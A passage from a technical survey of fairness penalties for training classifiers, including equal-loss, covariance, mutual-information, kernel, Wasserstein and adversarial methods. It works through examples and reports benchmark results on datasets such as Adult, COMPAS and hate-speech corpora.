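The fairret framework, which Buyl and colleagues published in 2023, covers equal accuracy in differentiable form through soft accuracy, although they did not test a penalty on it. Even so, Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no differentiable version of equal accuracy existed, and in 2026 that GAP was the only one they knew of.

Even earlier, Zafar and colleagues proposed a proxy for equal misclassification rates that could be used in training. They took the people a model misclassifies, measured how far each one lies from the decision boundary, and limited the covariance between this distance and group membership. A mistake far from the boundary counts for more than one close to it, so this measure can also differ from the gap in error rates.

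The formula for GAP was not new either. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023), in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, used the penalty

$$t \cdot \max\{0,\ |L_A - L_B| - \gamma\}^2$$

as a baseline for comparison, where $t$ is the penalty weight and $\gamma$ is the difference they allow. With $\gamma$ at zero and cross-entropy as the loss, this is GAP without the class weights.

### Equal loss as its own criterion

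Khalili and colleagues treat Equalized Loss, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, as a separate criterion from equal accuracy, and they stress that it differs from equal misclassification rates. Its advantage is that it compares the quality of the probabilities as well as the decisions, which matters in medical diagnosis, for example, where a doctor may act on the probability itself. It also works for regression, where there are no yes-or-no decisions to count.

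The difference between two convex functions need not be convex, so Equalized Loss is hard to optimise even for logistic regression. Khalili and colleagues get around this by searching for the right limit on one group's loss:

1. Choose a limit on group A's loss.
2. Find the model with the lowest loss for group B that respects the limit.
3. If group B's loss is still above the limit, raise the limit. Otherwise lower it.
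4. Repeat until the range of possible limits is very narrow.

Each search step solves a convex problem. The method finds the best model with equal losses on the two groups, provided the losses are strictly convex and a model fitted to one group alone does at least as well on that group as on the other. For neural networks, the researchers apply it only to the last layer.

A second method is faster but does not always find the best model. It starts from the model with the lowest overall loss and moves in a straight line towards the model that is best for the worse-served group, stopping when the two groups' losses are equal. The final overall loss is never higher than the worse-served group's starting loss.

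The table shows results on the Adult data for Black and White people, with a target difference of zero. The linear relaxation replaces the loss with a simpler function of the logit.

| Method | Overall cross-entropy | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.559 | 0.009 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.347 | 0.082 |
| Search over limits | 0.352 | 0.034 |
| Straight-line search | 0.352 | 0.028 |

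The penalty made the losses almost equal, but the model was nearly useless. About a quarter of the people in this dataset have a high income, and predicting that share for everyone would give a cross-entropy of about 0.56. The researchers doubled the penalty weight every 100 steps, so a fixed, moderate weight might have done better. But allowing the losses to differ by 0.1 hardly helped, as the overall loss with the penalty was still 0.540, compared with 0.344 for the search over limits.

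Khalili and colleagues also discuss bounded group loss, which sets a maximum loss for each group instead of a maximum difference between groups. Training under these limits is a convex problem when the losses are convex, and raising the better-off group's loss does not help to meet them.

### Differential Adjusted Parity

Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, do use soft accuracies. They calculate the soft balanced accuracy of each group and combine the average $\bar S$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ into a single score to maximise. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, it is

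$$\frac{\bar S - 0.5}{0.5}\,(1 - 2\sigma).$$

The score is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is perfect in both groups. The researchers say a model cannot score well by performing equally badly for both groups, because the score multiplies accuracy by consistency.

For two groups, this is easy to check. With soft balanced accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, the average is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Lowering the better group to 0.70 would reduce the score to 0.40. In general, if the accuracies are $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the higher, levelling down to $b$ costs

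$$(a-b)(2-a-b),$$

which is never negative.

In training, however, Sahyouni and colleagues multiply the standard deviation term by a weight β, which they vary from 0.1 to 100. If β is 3, the score in the example becomes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so levelling down to 0.40 is an improvement. They also add the ordinary cross-entropy, which discourages levelling down. When they used several racial groups in the COMPAS data, the unweighted score fell from 0.21 to 0.02 as β rose. A score that low means that the model is barely better than guessing or that its accuracy varies greatly between groups.

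They also compared soft balanced accuracy with plain soft accuracy on the Adult data and found no significant difference. With one pair of settings, the scores were 0.617 and 0.618 and the equalised odds gaps were 0.090 and 0.096. This does not show which is better for a classifier's own decisions, because the researchers tested the decisions of a separate random forest trained on the network's internal representations.

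### The class-wise loss

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, compare cross-entropies separately for each true label. Their total loss is

$$L + \lambda \sum_{y}\sum_{g} |L_{y,g} - L_y|,$$

where $L_{y,g}$ is the average loss for people in group $g$ with true label $y$, and $L_y$ is the average for everyone with that label. With two groups, the inner sum is simply the absolute difference between the groups' losses.

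This loss targets equalised odds because its sum covers every true label. With two labels, the term for positives encourages equal TPRs and the term for negatives encourages equal TNRs. Gupta and colleagues describe the loss as balancing false negative rates, which would be right if the sum covered only the positives. The confusion arises partly because Shen and colleagues call their goal equal opportunity but extend it to every class, since they also work with multi-class tasks.

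The link to error rates is again approximate. Shen and colleagues treat the average of $-\log q$ over the positives as an approximation of $-\log \text{TPR}$, and call minimising the loss difference "roughly equivalent" to minimising the TPR difference. If everyone in the earlier counterexample is an actual positive, the two groups have the same class-wise loss, although their TPRs are 100% and 50%.

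They also propose a global version, which compares each $L_{y,g}$ with the overall loss $L$ and so pushes all four losses towards the same value. The corresponding condition on error rates is that TPR and TNR are equal to each other and across both groups, which is when equalised odds and equal accuracy both hold.

They tested both versions on two tasks. The first was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with tweets grouped by whether they were in African American or Standard American English. Sentiment was correlated with dialect in the training data, where 40% of all tweets were happy and in African American English, and another 40% were sad and in Standard American English. The second task was to predict which of 28 occupations a short biography described, with women and men as the groups. The F1 score below equals overall accuracy when each case has one label, and the gap combines the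 TPR differences for all classes.

| Method | Tweets: F1 | Tweets: gap | Biographies: F1 | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.1 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
| Reweighted data | 76.2 | 14.7 | 76.2 | 8.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.8 | 15.4 | 81.8 | 10.8 |
| Class-wise loss | 75.0 | 10.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |
| Global version | 75.2 | 11.5 | 81.7 | 12.7 |

FairBatch, which changes how often each group is sampled during training, did better than both penalties on biographies. On tweets, the class-wise loss had the smallest gap.

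The class-wise loss raises the weight of the worse-served group by λ and lowers that of the better-served group by the same amount. Shen and colleagues tested each change separately. On biographies, raising only the worse-served group's weight cut the gap to 9.0, with an F1 of 80.0. Lowering only the better-served group's weight increased the gap to 19.2 and reduced F1 to 76.7. On tweets, the two changes worked better together.

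### Results for plain accuracy

In their 2025 experiments, Gupta and colleagues trained with class weights but measured unweighted accuracy. One dataset contained tweets, grouped by the dialect a model detected, and the smaller group was tweets in African American English. The other contained online comments about women or men, and the smaller group was comments about men. The table gives accuracies for a classifier based on the language model BERT.

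| | Tweets: larger group | Tweets: smaller group | Tweets: gap | Comments: larger group | Comments: smaller group | Comments: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90.4% | 84.5% | 5.9 | 86.4% | 82.5% | 3.9 |
| Class-wise loss | 87.8% | 86.9% | 1.0 | 85.2% | 83.4% | 1.8 |
| GAP | 87.4% | 87.3% | 0.1 | 84.5% | 84.2% | 0.3 |

GAP almost eliminated both accuracy gaps. Equalising losses can therefore equalise accuracies in practice, although it isn't guaranteed to. About half of each reduction came from lower accuracy for the larger group. Overall accuracy fell by 1.5 points on tweets and 0.3 on comments.

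The result on tweets offers limited reassurance because equal accuracy barely measures the bias that earlier researchers had warned about, which is wrongly flagging harmless tweets in African American English. Annotators had marked 8,725 of the 9,027 tweets in this dialect as toxic, so only 3% count as harmless. The model is wrong about 13% of the group's tweets, so it could flag every harmless one, or none of them, and still have the same accuracy.

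### Results for balanced accuracy

The 2026 experiments use two collections of social media posts, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and HateXplain. The model has a separate output for each group, which estimates whether a post is about that group. A group's accuracy is therefore the accuracy of its output, and its base rate is the share of posts about that group. In lending, by contrast, a single output scores people from different groups.

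The tables show balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The first covers the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

| | No penalty | Class-wise loss | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80.3 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Black | 86.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Latinx | 81.1 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 84.9 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| Native American | 65.0 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| Pacific Islander | 67.9 | 74.9 | 78.3 |
| White | 75.0 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
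| Average | 77.3 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Largest gap | 21.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |

The second covers HateXplain.

| | No penalty | Class-wise loss | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 76.8 | 75.9 | 74.3 |
| Arab | 73.4 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Asian | 81.8 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| Caucasian | 70.9 | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| Hispanic | 70.8 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| Average | 74.7 | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| Largest gap | 10.96 | 7.30 | 5.19 |

GAP produced the smallest gap on both datasets. On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, most of the reduction came from better results for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, the two groups with the fewest posts. The Black and Middle Eastern groups lost 3.1 and 1.5 points. On HateXplain, about three-quarters of the reduction came from a 4.3-point loss for Asians, the best-served group. The worst-served group gained only 1.5 points, and the African group lost 2.5. Gupta and colleagues count Asians as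 a minority in that dataset, so GAP does not always favour the smaller groups.

With RoBERTa, a larger language model, the gaps on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus were 19.8 points without a penalty, 14.9 with the class-wise loss and 6.5 with GAP. The Black and Middle Eastern groups again lost accuracy.

These results provide little evidence about equal accuracy, because both training and testing used balanced accuracy. Which group the model serves worse can depend on the measure. Only about 2,000 of the 44,816 posts in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus are about Native Americans, so an output that never detected those posts would have a balanced accuracy of 50% but a plain accuracy of about 96%. Almost half the posts are about Black people, so the two measures are nearly the same for that group, at about 87% without a penalty. By plain accuracy, the unpenalised model probably serves Native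 Americans better than Black people. If so, a penalty on plain accuracy would favour Black people rather than Native Americans.

Gupta and colleagues report the share of wrong labels across all groups, which gives an average plain accuracy of 92.4% without a penalty, 87.9% with the class-wise loss and 93.2% with GAP. They don't report plain accuracy for individual groups.

The choice of competitors also limits the comparison. GAP targets the tested measure more directly than the class-wise loss does. An adversarial method appears only in tests with two groups. The experiments include no penalty on soft accuracy or soft balanced accuracy, so they do not show whether comparing losses works better than this simpler alternative.

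## Penalties that make predictions independent of the group

Soft-rate penalties compare groups' average scores, so they miss differences between groups with the same average. Suppose half of group A scores 0.4 and half 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.1 and half 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, and a lender with a threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.7, it accepts nobody in group A and still accepts half of group B.

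A second family of penalties acts on any relationship between score and group. The goal is independence, which means that the scores have the same distribution in both groups:

$$P(s > \tau \mid G=A) = P(s > \tau \mid G=B) \quad\text{for every threshold } \tau.$$

*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls this condition strong demographic parity. Ordinary demographic parity requires the equation to hold only at the threshold in use, while independence guarantees it at any threshold the lender chooses. In the example, a lender that never moves its threshold from 0.5 already has demographic parity, but a penalty for dependence would still change everyone's score.

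A developer can use the same penalties for other criteria by applying them to part of the data. If actual positives have the same score distribution in both groups, the TPRs are equal at every threshold, which gives equal opportunity. If the same is true of actual negatives, the FPRs are equal too, which gives equalised odds. To enforce both conditions, the developer calculates the penalty separately for actual positives and actual negatives, and adds the two.

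### Covariance

Covariance is the weakest of these measures. Let $a_i$ be 1 for people in group A and 0 for people in group B, with average $\bar a$, and let $z_i$ be the logit. The covariance between group and logit is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)\,z_i = \bar a(1-\bar a)(\bar z_A - \bar z_B).$$

Zafar and colleagues use the signed distance from the decision boundary, which in logistic regression is the logit. The logit is linear in the model's parameters, so limiting the size of $C$ keeps the training problem convex. The right-hand side shows that covariance with a two-valued attribute is a rescaled difference in means. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) similarly finds that each training example has half as much influence through covariance as through a relaxed demographic parity penalty.

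The gradient of $C$ with respect to a logit is $(a_i-\bar a)/n$, which is the same for everyone in a group, regardless of their score. In the example, the logits are ±0.41 in group A and ±2.20 in group B. The logits average zero in both groups, so the covariance is zero and training does not change the difference between the groups.

Independence makes the covariance zero. Equal selection rates at one threshold do not guarantee that it is even approximately zero, although Zafar and colleagues write that they do. Suppose half of each group has a logit of −1, and the other half has a logit of 1 in group A and 5 in group B. The lender accepts half of each group, but the average logit is 0 in group A and 2 in group B, so the covariance is not zero.

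To limit gaps in error rates between groups, Zafar and colleagues calculate the covariance from misclassified negatives, misclassified positives or both. Their tests on synthetic data show why equalised odds needs both. In one test, the same group had the higher false positive rate (0.33 against 0.08) and the higher false negative rate (0.26 against 0.12). Limiting one gap could widen the other, and limiting both brought them close to zero but greatly reduced accuracy. When one group had the higher false positive rate and the other had the higher false negative rate, limiting either gap largely closed both.

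### Mutual information

The prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues penalises the mutual information between prediction and group. *MIFair* estimates this from soft rates. If $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the people, $r_g$ its soft selection rate and $\bar r$ the overall rate, the penalty for demographic parity is

$$I = \sum_g p_g\left[r_g\log\frac{r_g}{\bar r} + (1-r_g)\log\frac{1-r_g}{1-\bar r}\right].$$

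For the original lender, treating the selection rates of 0.55 and 0.35 as soft rates gives a value of 0.020. The gradient on a person's score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\log\frac{r_g}{1-r_g} - \log\frac{\bar r}{1-\bar r}\right],$$

or 0.40/n in group A and −0.42/n in group B. Again, everyone in a group gets the same gradient. The penalty depends only on the average scores, so it is zero in the example with different spreads. It makes a yes-or-no decision drawn at random from the score independent of the group, but not the score itself. In a later paper, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues hypothesised that a competing method, built from two naive Bayes classifiers, was fairer because it achieved independence in the actual decisions.

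Mutual information extends easily to many groups and many classes. On a task with three hair colours, *MIFair* cut the mutual information by 96%, with an accuracy loss of 9.1% at the strongest setting. But the formula weights each group by its size, so a large gap for a small group adds little. *MIFair* compared its penalty with an older one that adds up every group's gap equally, using 20 combinations of sex and race in the Adult data. At the strongest setting, *MIFair* had slightly lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054) but a larger sum of gaps (0.191 against 0.081). However, the older method's accuracy was only 0.602, whereas predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time and leave no gaps.

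### The kernel measure HSIC

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also detects differences in spread. It is easiest to understand as a change to the squared covariance between group and score, which is a sum over pairs of people:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(a_i-\bar a)(a_j-\bar a)\,s_i s_j.$$

HSIC replaces the product $s_i s_j$ with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

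$$\kappa(s_i,s_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s_i-s_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, HSIC is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, it is 0.058 for a width $\sigma$ of 0.2.

Gradient descent now treats people in the same group differently. It moves each score towards nearby scores from the other group and away from nearby scores in the same group. The effect is strongest between scores $\sigma$ apart and fades beyond that, so the kernel width $\sigma$ matters a great deal. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 2 makes HSIC in the example about 900 times smaller. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.02 makes HSIC slightly larger, but the scores are then so far apart relative to $\sigma$ that the gradient is practically zero.

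*AdapFair* (2024) makes the same criticism of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel distance between two distributions. With two groups and the kernel above, HSIC is the squared MMD multiplied by a constant that depends on the group sizes. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) introduces a normalised HSIC that is less sensitive to the kernel's settings.

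### Distances between score distributions

Optimal transport compares the groups' score distributions without a kernel. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For scores on a line, the calculation sorts each group and pairs people by rank, so the median of one group goes with the median of the other. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the average squared difference within these pairs. In the example, 0.4 pairs with 0.1 and 0.6 with 0.9, so both differences are 0.3 and the squared distance is 0.3² = 0.09. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) states that strong demographic parity holds if and only if the distance is zero.

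If $T(s)$ is the score at the same rank in the other group, the gradient for someone in a group of $n_g$ people is

$$\frac{2}{n_g}\,(s - T(s)).$$

In group A, gradient descent raises the scores of 0.6 and lowers those of 0.4, while in group B it moves both scores towards the middle. This effect grows with the distance between the groups' scores, so it persists even when the scores don't overlap. But the distance does not depend on the decision threshold. A difference between 0.90 and 0.95 counts as much as one between 0.48 and 0.53, although only the second can change a decision when the threshold is 0.5.

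The *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* returns to kernels. Write $K_{AA}$ for the average kernel value between two people in group A, $K_{BB}$ for the average within group B and $K_{AB}$ for the average across groups. The squared MMD and the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence combine the same three numbers:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = K_{AA}+K_{BB}-2K_{AB}, \qquad D_{CS} = \log K_{AA}+\log K_{BB}-2\log K_{AB}.$$

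With a width of 0.2, the averages in the example are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.18, which gives 0.93 for the squared MMD and 2.47 for the divergence. The logarithm keeps the gradient strong when the groups are far apart. $K_{AB}$ is then tiny and barely changes, but the gradient of its logarithm is that change divided by $K_{AB}$. The kernel's width still has to be chosen, and the paper sets it from the median distance between data points.

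The paper's theoretical argument is weaker. It proves that, for Gaussian distributions, the divergence never exceeds the KL divergence, and concludes that the divergence bounds unfairness more tightly. But a penalty does not control unfairness better just because it is smaller. Half the KL divergence also never exceeds the KL divergence, and using it would only halve the penalty weight.

### An adversary that predicts the group

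The adversary, the second model in adversarial debiasing, tries to predict each person's group from the classifier's output. It lowers its own loss $L_{adv}$, while the classifier minimises

$$L - \lambda L_{adv},$$

so it gains when the adversary does badly. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), the adversary's inputs determine the criterion. For demographic parity, it receives only the score. For equalised odds, it receives the score and the true label, and for equal opportunity it trains only on actual positives.

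Suppose the adversary gives person $i$ a probability $h_i$ of belonging to group A, and its logit has slope $u'(s_i)$ at that person's score. The gradient of the adversary's loss on the score is

$$(h_i-a_i)\,u'(s_i),$$

and the classifier moves the score in the direction that increases the loss. The pull is therefore strongest where the adversary is wrong by a wide margin or where its prediction changes steeply with the score.

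The penalty can detect only the dependence that its adversary can detect. In the example, if the adversary's logit is a straight-line function of the score, its best option is to give everyone a probability of 0.5. Its slope is then zero, so the gradient is zero too. A small neural network could learn that scores of 0.1 and 0.9 belong to group B and identify every member of both groups. An ideal adversary would capture the mutual information between the group and the whole score, which is more than the prejudice remover measures.

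The adversary can also take the classifier's internal representation of each person as input, instead of the score. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), which introduced the LAFTR method, proves that if such an adversary also receives the true label, its best achievable objective is an upper bound on the equalised odds gap of any classifier that uses the representation. The bound requires the best possible adversary, which training may not find. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (Lim, Xu and Zhou, 2026) likewise notes that an adversary guarantees demographic parity only if training makes the representation independent of the group.

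### Equal accuracy needs a different input

None of these penalties guarantees equal accuracy when applied to the score. Suppose half of each group scores 0.9 and half 0.1, so score and group are independent. If every decision is right in group A but each label in group B is set by a coin toss, the accuracies are 100% and 50%, even though both base rates are 0.50. Applying the penalty within each true label targets equalised odds, which does not guarantee equal accuracy when base rates differ.

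Accuracy depends on whether the score agrees with the label, so the penalty has to act on that agreement. One way is to replace the score in the penalty with $q$, the probability the model assigns to the true label. If $q$ has the same distribution in both groups, their accuracies are equal. *MIFair* more simply penalises the mutual information between the group and whether the prediction is correct.

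It tested this on eight groups in the Adult data, where the accuracy gaps were already modest before training with the penalty, all below 0.20. As the penalty weight rose, these gaps fell towards zero, but the gaps in selection rates shrank only slightly and some gaps in TPR grew.

In their published forms, the prejudice remover and HSIC both act on the prediction itself, so they target demographic parity. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) instead describes them as acting on the "prediction accuracy".

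### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han and colleagues built the Fair Fairness Benchmark to compare training methods under the same conditions. Earlier papers had prepared their data so differently that the accuracies they reported on Adult varied by up to 17 percentage points. The benchmark covers 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets, each with two classes and two groups. The methods compared include soft-rate penalties, the prejudice remover, HSIC, LAFTR and ordinary adversarial debiasing.

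HSIC offered the best overall trade-off between fairness and performance, especially on tabular data, but did less well on images. A higher penalty weight generally produced smaller disparities for every method except adversarial debiasing. On tabular and image data, fairness varied much more between runs than accuracy did.

The ranking applies to demographic parity. Han and colleagues measured the trade-off using the gap in selection rates and the area between the groups' cumulative score curves, which equals a version of the Wasserstein distance. HSIC directly penalises dependence between predictions and the group, so its success here is little evidence of how well it would achieve equalised odds.

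They also found that several popular datasets are poor tests of fairness. On German Credit, the equalised odds gap between women and men was 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 11.6 over ten trials. On a census task about moving house, the selection-rate gap was only 0.2 points, so a penalty has almost nothing to correct.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz experiments

The Cauchy–Schwarz paper compared five penalties on ten random splits of each dataset, choosing the settings by cross-validation. The table gives its results for women and men in the Adult data, with gaps in percentage points.

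| Penalty | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in average scores | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD between internal representations | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All five penalties nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates, but four increased the gap in TPR. The same happened with sex in the ACS Income data. Across Adult, COMPAS and ACS Income, with sex and race tested separately, the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty had the smallest TPR gap in all six cases, and the prejudice remover had the smallest selection-rate gap in four.

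The low TPR gaps are surprising, because the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty does not use the true labels and so does not target the TPR. The comparison also omits a penalty for equal opportunity, the obvious competitor. Small gaps in selection rate and TPR are not enough for equalised odds, which also requires equal FPRs. At Adult's base rates, if both sexes had a TPR of 0.50 and men had an FPR of 0.05, equal selection rates would require an FPR of 0.15 for women.

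### Optimal transport on boosted trees

Many companies use gradient-boosted trees for tabular data. These models add up many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the derivatives of the loss for every person. *OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) adds the Wasserstein derivative given above to the derivatives of the ordinary loss. Pairing people by rank is ambiguous because everyone who reaches the same leaf of a tree gets the same score, so the method matches people through the groups' cumulative distributions instead. For equalised odds, it conditions the penalty on the true label.

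They tested the method on census records of 34,003 people in Tennessee, predicting who earned over $50,000. They tried 100 random configurations of each method with five-fold cross-validation, and chose the configuration with the best weighted score, three-quarters performance and one-quarter fairness. They measured performance by PR AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of the TPR. The gaps are between women and men, in percentage points.

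| Method | Demographic parity: PR AUC | Demographic parity: gap | Equalised odds: PR AUC | Equalised odds: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.3 | 18.5 | 77.3 | 22.7 |
| Wasserstein penalty | 75.6 | 1.4 | 77.4 | 3.1 |
| Reductions, grid search | 74.2 | 0.9 | 77.1 | 22.2 |
| Reductions, exponentiated gradient | 60.2 | 0.6 | 60.6 | 7.4 |
| FairGBM | not tested | not tested | 76.2 | 9.2 |
| Wasserstein post-processing | 74.3 | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

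The reductions methods turn the fairness requirement into a series of reweighted training problems, and FairGBM constrains smooth versions of the error rates. The equalised odds result is more impressive because the penalty removed most of the gap without lowering PR AUC. For demographic parity, post-processing closed the gap completely with a small further loss of performance, but it requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. With several ethnic groups instead of two sexes, the penalty cut the largest selection-rate gap from 20.2 to 4.2 points, while PR AUC fell only from 76.9 to 76.3.

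On FairJob, a dataset of more than a million job advertisement records, the gap between the groups' selection rates fell only from 1.35 to 1.30 percentage points, but the ratio between them rose from 0.81 to 0.94. These figures imply that the higher selection rate rose from about 7% to 23%, so the ratio improved mainly because the model selected far more people.

### The stability of adversarial training

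Adversarial training can work well. *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018) trained a recidivism model on 8,230 records and reduced the racial gaps to 0.01 in the false positive rate and 0.02 in the false negative rate, while AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. The researchers selected this model after tuning, so the result does not show how often training would perform this well.

*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) tested that by repeating the training over a grid of settings. The outcomes varied widely, even among models that were similarly fair. They varied much less when the adversary trained a correction to an existing model instead of the whole model, and the best accuracies were about the same. The paper attributes this to the correction staying close to an already accurate model, which makes training less likely to jump between very different solutions.

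The benchmark by Han and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Ordinary adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, with no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and changing the penalty weight did not reliably control the results. Yet LAFTR, which also uses an adversary, had the most stable fairness of the methods tested. LAFTR applies the adversary to the internal representation and adds a loss for reconstructing the original data, so the instability of ordinary adversarial debiasing may come from how the adversary is set up rather than from using one.

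## Why a zero penalty can leave unequal decisions

A penalty on soft selection rates can be zero even when the model accepts one group at twice the rate of the other. Suppose four people in group A all score 0.6, and four people in group B score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The average score is 0.6 in both groups, so the squared difference in soft selection rates and its gradient are both zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts everyone in group A and only half of group B.

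This happens because a group's average score is also its selection rate averaged over every possible threshold:

$$\text{average score} = \int_0^1 P(s>\tau)\,d\tau.$$

| Threshold | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0% | 50% | −50 points |
| Above 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The two middle ranges are equally wide, so their gaps cancel. The soft rates are equal on average over all thresholds, but the lender uses only one threshold.

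*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the surrogate gap as the disparity in actual decisions (the hard gap) minus the disparity in the surrogate. Here it is 0.50 − 0 = 0.50. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that the surrogate gap can come arbitrarily close to 1 when the surrogate uses soft rates. If everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores 0.49, the soft gap is 0.02 and the hard gap is 1. The soft gap can also be larger than the hard gap. With scores of 0.99 and 0.51, the soft gap is 0.48 but the hard gap is 0, because the model accepts everyone. Multiplying the soft gap by a constant cannot correct both errors.

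### Sharpening the sigmoid

The usual remedy is to make the sigmoid steeper, so that it looks more like a step. If $z$ is the logit, the sharpened score is

$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wz}},$$

where $w$ is the sharpening factor. With a factor of 5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.88, while 0.9 becomes almost exactly 1 and 0.3 becomes 0.014. The average is now 0.88 in group A and 0.51 in group B, so the penalty is no longer zero. The sharpened gap of 0.38 is still below the hard gap of 0.50. It is a weighted average of the gaps at different thresholds, with 90% of the weight on thresholds between 0.36 and 0.64.

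Sharpening also changes which people affect training. The slope of the sharpened score with respect to the logit is $w\,u(1-u)$:

| Original score | No sharpening | Factor of 5 | Factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.0000 |

With a factor of 5, the penalty lowers the logits in group A about seven times as strongly as it raises those of the two rejected people in group B. Training therefore tends to close the gap by rejecting people in A. With a factor of 20, the sharpened gap is almost exactly 0.50, but hardly any gradient is left to reduce it.

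Yao and colleagues warn that a very large factor makes training harder for this reason. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, found no such difficulty and got better results with larger factors. But they set a hard limit on the surrogate instead of adding a penalty, and they recommend second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the functions. They often got better results with a different surrogate, a straight ramp with rounded corners. Its slope falls as the inverse square of the distance from the threshold instead of exponentially, which leaves more gradient for people whose scores are far from the threshold.

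Sharpening factors are comparable only if they apply to the same quantity. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) uses a factor of 8 on COMPAS. A factor of 8 turns a score of 0.6 into 0.96 when applied to the logit, but only into 0.69 when applied to the score's distance from 0.5, as in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*. Near 0.5, the logit changes four times as fast as the score, so scaling the distance requires a factor about four times as large for the same effect.

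### Five surrogates compared

Yao and colleagues compare the sigmoid and its sharpened version with three surrogates that have no upper limit. The table shows all five applied to the example.

| Surrogate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $z$ | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Hinge | $\max(z+1,\,0)$ | 1.41 | 1.67 | −0.27 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log(1+e^{z})$ | 0.92 | 1.33 | −0.41 |
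| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Sharpened sigmoid, factor of 5 | $1/(1+e^{-5z})$ | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Actual decisions | 1 if $z>0$, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A penalty on any of the three unbounded surrogates would move the scores in the wrong direction, raising those of group A, which the model already favours, and lowering those of group B.

The cause is the two people with scores of 0.9, who are far from the decision boundary. Yao and colleagues call such people "large margin points". In a group of 100, raising one person's logit from 2 to 22 changes no decision. It raises the group's average logit by 0.20 but the average sigmoid by only 0.001. In a logistic regression, large margin points made up 7.6% of the test data on Adult, 5.1% on COMPAS and 0.8% on Bank, and the model accepted almost all of them. These points also make the unbounded surrogates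 less stable.

Yao and colleagues tested the surrogates as demographic parity penalties on a linear classifier. The groups were women and men in Adult, two age groups in Bank, and African-American and Caucasian defendants in COMPAS. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Surrogate | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Bank: accuracy | Bank: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
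| No penalty | 83.8% | 18.2 | 91.0% | 19.2 | 66.6% | 28.1 |
| Linear | 81.0% | 6.0 | 89.2% | 3.7 | 63.6% | 3.9 |
| Hinge | 80.8% | 5.1 | 89.1% | 3.5 | 62.5% | 3.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 80.8% | 5.2 | 89.4% | 4.3 | 62.9% | 3.9 |
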